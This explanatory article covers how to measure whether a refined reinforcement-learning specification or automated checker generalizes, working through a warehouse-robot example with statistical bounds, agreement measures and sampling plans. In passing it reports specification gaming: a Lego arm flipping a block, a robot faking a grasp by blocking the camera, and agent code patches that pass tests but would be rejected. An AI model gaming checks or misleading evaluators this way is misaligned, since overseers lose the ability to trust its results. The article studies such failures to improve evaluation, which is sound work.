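# Measuring whether a refined reinforcement-learning specification generalizes beyond its fitting examples

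## What is a refined specification, and what does it mean for it to generalize?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Running a policy in an environment, such as a simulator or a real building, produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states the program passed through and the actions it took in them. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a particular policy. Environments involve chance, and many policies choose actions partly at random, so two rollouts of the same policy usually differ. For measurement, a policy amounts to a probability distribution over trajectories, and each rollout is one sample from it.

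The traditional way to specify what earns reward is a reward function, which assigns a number to every step. The algorithm then adds up the numbers, usually giving later steps less weight. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) treats the reward function as one form of specification among several. Other specifications require that something eventually happens (reachability) or never happens (safety), or combine such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Under a logical specification, a policy's value is the probability that one of its rollouts satisfies the formula.

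A "specification" here is any rule that gives each trajectory a verdict or a score, and from which the training reward is derived. In the simplest case, it is a function φ that takes a whole trajectory τ and returns accept or reject. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) defines a logical specification in essentially this way. Training could give a reward of 1 for an accepted rollout and 0 for a rejected one, although practical algorithms usually derive a denser reward that guides the learner along the way. A test suite for a piece of code fits the same definition, with the code as the trajectory.

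### A rule that matches forty judgments

Suppose a robot carries boxes in a warehouse where people work in a marked zone. Its engineers begin with the rule "reach the shelf without entering the marked zone". *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) lists the temporal-logic operators needed to write this rule: "finally" (at some step), "globally" (at every step) and "not". The rule becomes "finally at the shelf, and globally not in the zone". This formula classifies every possible trajectory of the robot as satisfying or violating the rule, including the many trajectories nobody has seen.

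The warehouse manager now watches 40 rollouts and accepts or rejects each one. She rejects some that satisfy the rule but in which the robot reached the shelf by driving into it. She also accepts some that break the rule, in which one wheel ran over the painted line. A search program tries amendments to the rule until one matches her verdicts on all 40 rollouts: "reach the shelf and stop in front of it, and never let the robot's centre enter the zone". This amended rule is a refined specification, and the 40 judged rollouts are its fitting examples.

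Checks on text from language models can be refined in the same way. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool in which a language model proposes criteria and writes several candidate true-or-false checks for each. The tool keeps the checks that best match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Logicians use "refinement" more narrowly. For Ambadkar and colleagues, a new formula refines an old one only if every trajectory that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old, and their method uses no human judgments. The robot's new rule is not a refinement in this sense, because it accepts the wheel-on-the-line runs that the old rule rejected.

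### The disagreement rate and its parts

The new rule can err in either direction on further rollouts. A wide box may hang over the zone while the robot's centre stays outside it, in which case the rule accepts a rollout that the manager rejects (a false acceptance). The rule may also reject a rollout that the manager approves (a false rejection), such as one where the robot swerves briefly into the empty zone to avoid a falling pallet.

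Write h(τ) for the human verdict on a trajectory. The disagreement rate of specification φ under policy π is

D(φ, π) = P(φ(τ) ≠ h(τ)), with τ drawn from π.

The base policy is the one whose rollouts the manager judged, before any training against the refined rule. Under it the example has these fixed percentages of all rollouts:

| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rule accepts | 19% | 1% | 20% |
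| Refined rule rejects | 1% | 79% | 80% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The false acceptance and false rejection rates are each 1%, and the disagreement rate is their sum, 2%. In a real project nobody knows these rates, but the example sets them so that the estimates can be compared with the true values.

In the top row of the table, the rule accepts 20% of rollouts, and the manager would reject one in twenty of those, so the wrong share of accepted rollouts is 5%. This share matters most to anyone who plans to rely on whatever passes the check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a study of training on automatically checked answers, calls it the "hacked share" and assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, which would make the lower left cell of the table zero. The share can be far larger than 5%. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into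 Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs scored by automated tests. METR reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure is better evidence about the tests than about what such agents could do with it.

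Published error rates are often calculated separately for wrong and right answers, rather than as shares of all rollouts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the chance that a wrong answer is accepted, and the false negative rate as the chance that a right answer is rejected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate noise rates for the two kinds of error. If we treat the manager's verdict as correct, the robot's false positive rate is 1/80, or 1.25%, and its false negative rate is 1/20, or 5%. Reading that 5% as a share of all rollouts would overstate the number of false negatives fivefold.

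The overall disagreement rate can also make a useless rule look good. A specification that rejects everything would teach the robot nothing, yet it disagrees with the manager on only 20% of base-policy rollouts and has a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Why the rate needs a policy

D depends on its second argument as much as on its first. The disagreement rate can change even if the rule and the manager's standards stay fixed and only the robot's behaviour changes. If the robot never leaves its dock, the rule and the manager both reject every rollout, so the rate is 0%. If it always carries a wide box along the edge of the zone, with the box hanging over the line, and then parks neatly at the shelf, the rate is 100%. In Moya and colleagues' formal version, the sets of correct and wrongly accepted responses stay fixed throughout training, while the policy changes how often it samples from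 each. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured case in which a checker that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% as the model producing them grew stronger.

The two obvious ways to measure generalization without reference to a policy both have problems. The first is to take the share of all possible trajectories that the rule misjudges. This share depends on how the trajectories are weighted, and giving every sequence of actions equal weight describes a robot that moves at random and mostly gets nowhere. The second is to require that the rule never be badly wrong on any trajectory. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, review similarly strict definitions for reward functions and find them unusable. One definition treats a stand-in reward as safe to optimize only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. Another bounds the gap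 between the two rewards in every state, but in many realistic cases the gap is arbitrarily large in some states.

Their own definition again depends on a policy. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they usually do. The definition does not limit how much the proxy and the true reward can differ in situations the base policy never reaches. Because it concerns correlation at single steps, it does not translate directly into a disagreement rate over whole trajectories, but the dependence on a policy is the same. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still builds on this definition.

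### Three error rates for one rule

Three error rates matter when asking whether the refined rule generalizes. The rule's error is 0 out of 40 on the fitting examples and 2% on new rollouts of the base policy. Its error on rollouts of the trained policy, which results from training the robot against the refined rule, could be anything, because the table doesn't constrain it.

Going from the 40 examples to the 2% is the familiar statistical problem of generalization. The new rollouts come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the difficulty is that the search program chose the rule because it fitted those 40. Going from the base policy to the trained policy is a different problem because training changes the distribution of rollouts, which is called policy shift. Training pushes the robot towards trajectories that the rule accepts, regardless of the manager's opinion. In Moya and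 colleagues' formulation, the training objective depends only on the probability of acceptance, so rightly and wrongly accepted rollouts count the same.

A careful study can therefore establish the 2% beyond reasonable doubt without determining the number that matters after training. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the checker error rates they collected were measured on a fixed set of outputs, while a checker in training is applied to outputs that keep changing.

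### A bad rule and a bad robot

The largest cell in the table, 79%, holds rollouts that the rule correctly rejects because the policy failed: the robot got lost, hit something, or cut through the zone. The 20% acceptance rate therefore mostly reflects how good the robot is, while the rule's accuracy on the robot's rollouts shows up in the 2% disagreement rate. In one test by Ambadkar and colleagues, on a grid of 100 rooms with randomized walls, an existing learning algorithm satisfied its specification only about 20% of the time. That is a poor result for the policy, but it isn't evidence that the formula specified the wrong task. A correct formula can still be too coarse to learn from, which is the problem their method fixes.

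In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the opposite case. Researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. This policy did very well by the specification, and Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. More training is a sensible response when a robot gets lost, but it would have made the Lego arm flip the block more reliably.

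### Scores and pairwise preferences

Many specifications return a score. For a reward function, the score is the return, the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory. If the engineers set a pass mark, it becomes part of the specification and turns the score into a verdict, so every definition above applies. Without a pass mark, they can ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the specification scores the person's preferred trajectory higher, and the disagreement rate is the remaining share.

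A close relative of ranking accuracy is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed as a measure of how well a reward function reflects a person's preferences. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P counts the pairs that person and reward function order the same way, Q the pairs they order oppositely, X the pairs tied only under the reward function and Y those tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1. With no ties it equals twice the ranking accuracy minus one, so agreement on 12 pairs out of 15 gives an accuracy of 80% and a coefficient of 0.6. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, sort judged pairs in much the same way before they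 correct a hand-written reward.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, against an expert's choices in 15 pairs of clips. Six saw the coefficient after each change, while five saw only the returns. Policies trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of rollouts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the other group. The difference was significant by the study's test, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 points.

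When a specification is tested on pairs of rollouts instead of individual verdicts, the rate depends on the policies that supply both members of each pair. If most pairs are easy contrasts, such as a crash and a soft landing, almost any reward function will look accurate. A specification can also rank two unacceptable rollouts correctly, so pairwise testing has no equivalent to the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong until someone sets a pass mark.

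### The verdict and the intent behind it

Everything so far has measured the rule against what the manager recorded, which may differ from what she wants. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the classic example, from a system that learned goals from people's choices between short video clips. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A specification that reproduced the evaluators' approval of this trick would have had a disagreement rate of zero on those clips. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

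People's intent can also change as they judge. Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners grade outputs and found that grading changed their criteria, so much that some went back and changed earlier grades. They call this criteria drift. If the manager would judge the first ten rollouts differently after seeing the fortieth, her 40 verdicts don't reflect a single standard that the rule could match.

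Suppose the manager's recorded verdict differs from her intent on 3% of base-policy rollouts, and the rule differs from her verdict on 2%. With only two possible verdicts, the rule differs from her intent exactly when one of these errors occurs without the other. If they never coincide, the rule is wrong on 5% of rollouts. If the rule disagrees with her verdict only where she slipped, it is wrong on 1%. Held-out judgments, meaning verdicts on trajectories that played no part in the refinement, estimate only the 2% and don't show how often the errors coincide. Random inconsistency in verdicts is easier to handle, and METR adjusted its result for noise in the maintainers' decisions. A camera angle that misleads every evaluator in the same way is harder to detect because it doesn't make their verdicts inconsistent.

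Having someone read the formula is not a reliable substitute for collecting judgments. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They also leaned towards saying yes, which raised their accuracy on valid specifications and lowered it on invalid ones.

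## What do agreement with the fitting examples and with held-out human judgments show?

The refined rule matches the warehouse manager's verdicts on all 40 fitting examples, but other rules match them too. With F for "finally", G for "globally", U for "until" and ¬ for "not", the refined rule is

F stopped ∧ G ¬centre,

where "stopped" means that the robot has stopped in front of the shelf and "centre" means that its centre is inside the marked zone. Another candidate is

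¬centre U stopped,

which keeps the centre out of the zone until the robot stops at the shelf and demands nothing afterwards. Suppose that in none of the 40 rollouts did the robot stop correctly and then cut through the zone on its way back to the dock. The two formulas then give identical verdicts on all 40, and they part ways on the first rollout where the robot does take that shortcut.

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar case with a robot that empties waste bins. The formula "visit the office, and later the container" correctly separates one accepted run from one rejected run. It fails on two more rejected runs, in which the robot drove through a wet area, so it needs an extra clause about staying dry.

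Each new example eliminates some formulas, but there are a great many to eliminate. In *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) count the formulas in a simple temporal logic when the trajectories use only two letters. The number grows about sevenfold with each symbol added to the formula. Their grammar yields roughly 850,000 formulas of nine symbols or fewer, although many of these express the same condition.

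Some of the remaining differences are harmless. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) found that in a simulated taxi task, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, then deliver" agree on every run the simulator can produce, because no delivery happens without a pickup.

### What forty matches can prove

A standard result in learning theory limits how wrong a rule can be if it fits all its examples. Let H be a finite set of candidate specifications, fixed before anyone looks at the verdicts, and let the n examples be independent rollouts of the base policy. A candidate whose disagreement rate exceeds ε matches any one verdict with probability below 1 − ε. It matches all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that at least one such bad candidate in H fits everything is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn).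 Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate in H that fits all n examples has a disagreement rate of at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For the robot, n is 40. If the search program chose from a million candidates and δ is 0.05, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0)/40, or about 42%. The rule that rejects everything disagrees with the manager on only 20% of base-policy rollouts, so the bound is too weak to exclude rules that do worse than rejecting everything. To bring the bound down to 2%, the manager would have to judge about 840 rollouts, and the search would have to find a candidate that matched her on every one.

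The 42% is a worst case. The refined rule's actual rate is 2%, but the engineers can't infer that from the 40 matches. If they let the search return a rule that misses a few examples, they need a weaker bound. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives one for finite sets of rules. It adds √(ln(|H|/δ)/(2n)) to the error rate on the examples, which is 46 percentage points for the robot.

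Real projects can easily violate the condition that H is fixed in advance. The robot's engineers may have thought of tracking the robot's centre only after seeing the manager accept runs with a wheel on the line. If different verdicts would have led them to add a different term, such as the position of the box, then H also includes the formulas using that term, so |H| is larger than the number of formulas the program tried.

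### What a preference for short formulas buys

The bound splits the risk δ equally among the candidates, but the engineers can split it unevenly. Before seeing any verdicts, they give each formula φ a weight P(φ), with weights that sum to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(φ)), so a formula with a larger weight gets a better guarantee. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states the square-root version of this result under its usual name, the Occam's razor bound.

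Suppose the engineers divide half the weight among the 1,000 shortest formulas and the other half among the rest of the million. If the search returns one of the 1,000, its bound falls from 42% to (ln 2,000 + ln 20)/40, or about 26%. For a longer formula, the bound rises from 42% to 44%. The 26% bound is still above the error of the rule that rejects everything. The bound also improves only if a short formula fits the data. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) states this condition for every prior weighting of this kind.

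The theorem holds because there are few short formulas, so one of them is unlikely to fit 40 verdicts by accident. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls this kind of theorem surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. But it doesn't follow that the manager's intent is simple. If a negated letter counts as one symbol, the until-formula above has three symbols and the refined rule has five. A search for the shortest formula would return the until-formula, which is wrong if she minds the shortcut home.

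Most research on learning temporal formulas nevertheless looks for the shortest formula that fits. Neider and Roy (2025) explain in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that a formula that merely lists the differences between accepted and rejected examples will overfit. The shortest formula need not be unique, as Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved that finding one is NP-complete for several small fragments of the logic, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) proved the same in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* for formulas with any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" and "until". Raha and colleagues' algorithm runs faster because it doesn't guarantee a shortest formula. The weighted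 bound still holds for the formula it returns, since the bound depends on that formula's weight and not on whether a shorter one exists.

### Choosing which trajectories to judge

Forty random rollouts are an inefficient way to separate candidates, because all the plausible rules agree on most of them. Roy and Huang's program keeps a list of all formulas that fit the verdicts so far and compares its current top candidate with a rival. It then constructs a trajectory on which the two disagree and requests a verdict on it. Either verdict eliminates at least one formula. In the warehouse, a single verdict on a rollout that stops at the shelf and then crosses the zone would decide between the two formulas above.

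In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found a formula equivalent to the target in every run when it compared all rivals. It needed an average of 16.2 verdicts when it could construct any trajectory and 12.5 when it was limited to those a simulated environment allowed, though it generated up to 5.1 million candidates for the largest targets. The conditions were favourable because a simulated teacher answered without mistakes and the program knew the target's size to within one symbol. A manager's intent might not correspond to any formula in the list. Verdicts collected this way also can't be used to estimate the disagreement rate, because the program picks trajectories on which rival formulas differ rather than drawing them from the robot's policy.

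### Reward functions that suit one learning algorithm

People who write reward functions by hand can also overfit, to training runs rather than to judged trajectories. A designer tries a reward function, watches how the trained agent performs, adjusts the numbers and trains again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how well reward functions designed this way carry over to other conditions. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

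In the first experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions, ten times each, with the standard Q-learning algorithm. They ranked the functions by how much true success the agents accumulated during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 when the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count) changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

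A further experiment compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written reward functions. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth. One reward function did well with the DDQN algorithm and badly with A2C. Over 30 repeat runs, the 90% bounds on its average success were roughly 95,000 to 183,000 steps with DDQN, and at most 59,000 with A2C.

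These rankings depend on success accumulated during training, which reflects both how quickly an algorithm learns from a reward function and which behaviour the function favours. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that most of the functions specify the wrong task.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a function that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had previously tried another that clearly beat it under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, a fairly loose criterion because one better result under one algorithm is enough.

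More seriously, 53% of the 30 participants submitted a function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout its best policy did not match the best policy under the true measure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions were valid, but only 47% were valid with food and water in opposite corners. One participant's function gave a reward of 0.5 for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this function was to stay by the water and go hungry.

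A single toy task can't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere. But the participants had an easier job than most designers, because every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure of success. Even so, 97% of the participants added other rewards.

### What to hold out

The engineers could freeze the refined rule, run the base policy again and ask the manager to judge the new rollouts. Her new verdicts would not have influenced the choice of rule, so the bound would have to cover only one candidate and the term ln|H| would disappear. Roy and Huang prove that if a fixed formula matches all P fresh verdicts, then with confidence 1 − δ its disagreement rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P. Forty matches now give a bound of 7.5% instead of 42%, and sixty give 5%. This bound holds for one test of one frozen rule, and engineers who refine the rule again after seeing the results need a looser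 bound.

A wrong formula can pass such a test. Roy and Huang also ran a quicker version of their program that compared only three rivals at a time, and in the simulated environments it stopped on a wrong formula in 135 runs. Sixty random rollouts exposed 3 of these formulas, and 300 exposed 21. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random rollouts, so the test correctly indicated a low disagreement rate under the policy that produced the rollouts.

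Held-out clips also need to differ substantially from the fitting examples. If the engineers cut ten overlapping clips from each of 20 rollouts and shuffle them before splitting, nearly every held-out clip will have a near-duplicate among the fitting examples. The rule will do well on these clips even if it fails elsewhere, and the 200 judgments will carry little more information than 20. To prevent this, the engineers can keep all clips from one rollout, and preferably all rollouts from one task or start state, on the same side of the split. In the reward-design study, a test that only placed food and water in adjacent corners would have passed 25 of the 30 submitted functions, but at least 11 of those 25 fail when food and water are in opposite corners.

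A split by start state is a stricter test of generalization than a random split. If the robot will always start from the same ten docks, independent rollouts from those docks are the right test, and holding out whole docks will probably overstate the error. A random split will probably understate the error if the warehouse is about to add docks.

Keeping tuning data separate from validation data also matters when the specification is a rubric that a language model applies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that tools for building LLM judges rarely do this. He counts even informal changes, such as adjusting the prompt after reading the disagreements, as contamination.

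### Raw agreement and chance

A rule that rejects everything scores 80% agreement with the manager because the robot fails 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let P_o be the observed agreement, and let P_e be the agreement to expect if the rule and the manager kept their overall acceptance rates but gave their verdicts independently of each other. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

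The refined rule and the manager each accept 20% of rollouts, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. With 98% observed agreement, kappa is 0.30/0.32, or 0.94. For the rule that rejects everything, observed and expected agreement are both 0.8, so kappa is zero.

The correction can be large in practice. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 evaluation, compares 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. The best model agreed with the reference verdicts on 85% of items but had a kappa of 0.51.

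Kappa has its own weakness when one verdict is rare. Suppose the manager rejects only 1% of a much better robot's rollouts, and the rule accepts all of those bad rollouts and wrongly rejects another 1% of the total. The disagreement rate is still 2%, but kappa falls to about −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a real example. One automatic judge had a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that rarely occurred, despite high raw agreement.

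*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against kappa for choosing judges partly for this reason, and recommends averaging the share of good items that the judge recognizes and the share of bad ones. The three measures compare as follows:

| | Disagreement rate | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rule, base policy | 2% | 0.94 | 96.9% |
| Rule that rejects everything, base policy | 20% | 0 | 50% |
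| Rule that misses every bad rollout, better robot | 2% | −0.01 | 49.5% |

The low kappa in the last row is a reason for concern, because the rule catches none of the rollouts that the manager rejects. However, the manager rejects so few that the value depends on only a handful of verdicts. Publishing all four counts (both accept, both reject, and the two kinds of disagreement) lets readers calculate whichever measure they need and see how few cases support it.

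### When some labels are wrong

Suppose an assistant types the manager's verdicts into a database and presses the wrong key 5% of the time, at random. A typed verdict differs from the rule's in two situations: the manager disagrees with the rule and the assistant types correctly, or she agrees with it and the assistant slips. If d is the true disagreement rate and η the rate of slips, the observed rate is

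o = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%.

Almost three quarters of the apparent disagreements are typing errors. Solving for d gives the correction

d = (o − η) / (1 − 2η) = (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 2%.

The engineers can estimate η by having the assistant enter the same verdicts twice. If the slips are independent, the two entries differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 9.5% when η is 5%.

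The correction is unreliable when the true disagreement rate is lower than the slip rate. If the engineers assume a slip rate of 5% and the real one is 4%, they get a disagreement rate of 0.9% instead of 2%; if the real one is 6%, they get 3.1%. Slips also increase sampling error. With 500 verdicts, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.3 percentage points, twice what it would be without slips, and the estimate can be negative. As η approaches 50%, the labels become nearly random and the denominator approaches zero.

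The formula fails if the errors are not random with respect to the rule. Suppose a camera angle hides the overhanging boxes, so that the manager approves exactly the rollouts that the rule wrongly accepts. These mistakes remove disagreements from the record, and double entry won't reveal them. Subtracting an allowance for noise then lowers an estimate that is already too low.

Wrong labels damage the refinement as well as the test. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being mistyped, the chance that all 40 fitting verdicts are correct is only 13%, so a search that requires a perfect match will probably fit the rule to a typing error. Raha and colleagues therefore define a noisy version of the learning problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share of the examples. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*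 (2026) takes the same approach. An allowance of 5% would let the robot's rule disagree with two of the 40 verdicts.

### Adding a cheap automatic judge

The manager only has time to judge a limited number of rollouts, but a language model could read the robot's logs and judge thousands. The model's verdicts will be biased in unknown ways. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses a small set of human verdicts to measure that bias and correct for it.

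Take 1,000 new rollouts of the base policy. The automatic judge assesses all of them, and the manager assesses 100 chosen at random. For each rollout, let F be 1 if the rule disagrees with the automatic judge and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the manager. The estimate of the disagreement rate is

(mean of Y on the 100) + λ × (mean of F on the other 900 − mean of F on the 100).

The first term uses the manager's verdicts alone. The second adjusts it if the 100 rollouts look easier or harder than the rest, and the weight λ reflects how closely the automatic judge tracks the manager. Suppose the manager disagrees with the rule on 3 of the 100, and the automatic judge disagrees on those 3 and 4 others. On the remaining 900, the automatic judge disagrees on 6%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3% + (6% − 7%) = 2%, but the judge's false alarms make this estimate noisier than one based on the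 manager's verdicts alone. The weight that minimizes the variance is about 0.39, which gives 2.6%.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between Y and F. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of human verdicts that would achieve the same precision without the automatic judge:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

with n human verdicts among N rollouts. In the example ρ² is 0.41, so the 100 verdicts are worth about 159. Arawjo's simulations suggest that ρ² should be at least 0.4 for a worthwhile gain, and that an automatic judge below 0.2 isn't worth using.

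More surprisingly, he found that skipping the correction can cause false alarms even when the judge agrees well with humans. He simulated comparisons between equally good systems, in which a sound statistical test reports a difference 5% of the time. In one setting with yes-or-no verdicts, tests on the raw scores of a judge with a kappa of 0.81 reported a difference about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, false alarms were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually describe as almost perfect. A judge that agrees well with humans can still have a small, consistent bias, which looks like a real difference between the systems when there are many automatic scores. The corrected tests stayed close to 5%. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, although Arawjo also checked the corrected tests on scores from real judges.

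He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets 15 as a minimum. Many more are needed if the disagreement rate is 2%, because there is then a 55% chance that 30 verdicts contain no disagreement. Such a sample cannot be used to test whether the automatic judge can recognize one.

The method also requires the manager to judge a random sample of rollouts. If she picks the interesting ones, she measures the automatic judge's bias only on interesting rollouts. For the same reason, both sets of rollouts must come from one distribution, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) specifies. Her verdicts on base-policy rollouts can't correct the automatic judge's verdicts on a trained policy's rollouts, because the judge may make different mistakes on those and the manager may be easier to mislead.

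## How many labelled rollouts does a statistical guarantee need?

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system with random behaviour satisfies a formal property. As Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger describe in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), it simulates finitely many runs, analyses the outcomes statistically, and reports an interval for the probability that the property holds. The interval may miss the true probability, but the user sets the maximum risk of this. The user needs to be able to run the system but doesn't need to know how it works inside. If the system has to choose between actions, the simulation must follow a given strategy, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025). For a robot, this strategy is its policy.

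People normally use the method to test a system against a formula they assume is correct. The warehouse engineers could use it to estimate how often the base policy satisfies the refined rule. They would need only computing time, and the answer would be close to 20%. To test the rule itself, they have to change the property being checked to "the rule and the manager give different verdicts". The probability of this property under the base policy is the disagreement rate D. The same statistics apply because they only require independent yes-or-no samples.

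However, the manager must now judge every sample. If she takes a minute per rollout, a thousand samples will take her about two working days, so the choice of statistical method matters much more than in ordinary model checking.

### Estimating the rate to within one point

The simplest guarantee comes from an inequality that Okamoto proved for proportions in 1959, better known by the name of Hoeffding, who generalized it. If D̂ is the share of disagreements among n verdicts, then

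P(D̂ − D ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Allowing a total risk of δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The formula then requires 18,445 verdicts, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. The manager would need 38 eight-hour days to give that many verdicts.

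This number is so large partly because the formula doesn't use the rate, so it has to work even if the rule and the manager disagree half the time, when the observed share varies most from sample to sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have that probability. Guaranteeing ±1 point then takes 9,701 verdicts in the worst case. In the experiments in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), Clopper–Pearson always needed fewer samples than Okamoto's bound, and Budde and colleagues recommend against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities.

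Even 9,701 verdicts is far more than the engineers need if the disagreement rate is near zero, and they can reduce the number by working in two steps. Suppose the manager first judges 200 rollouts and disagrees with the rule on 4. If the engineers allot one percentage point of their 5% risk to this step, they can conclude that the rate is at most 5.7%. In that range, about 2,400 more verdicts give an estimate within one percentage point at the remaining 4% risk, for a total of about 2,600.

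### Showing that the rate is low

Engineers often need only an upper limit on the disagreement rate, and an unbroken run of agreements on fresh rollouts provides one, just as 40 matches gave a limit of 7.5%. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, 299 verdicts without a disagreement show at 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%. The manager could give that many verdicts in five hours. The number 299 comes from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. The two-sided version allows only a 2.5% risk of error at the upper limit, so it needs 368 verdicts. Hoeffding's inequality is particularly weak here, because 299 verdicts without a disagreement would only establish a limit of 7.1%.

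The refined rule has a true rate of 2%, so it should fail this test, and it does so 99.8% of the time. But the test also fails many good rules. A rule with a rate of 0.5% gets through 299 verdicts without a disagreement only 22% of the time. Engineers who expect an occasional disagreement can allow for it in advance by collecting more verdicts:

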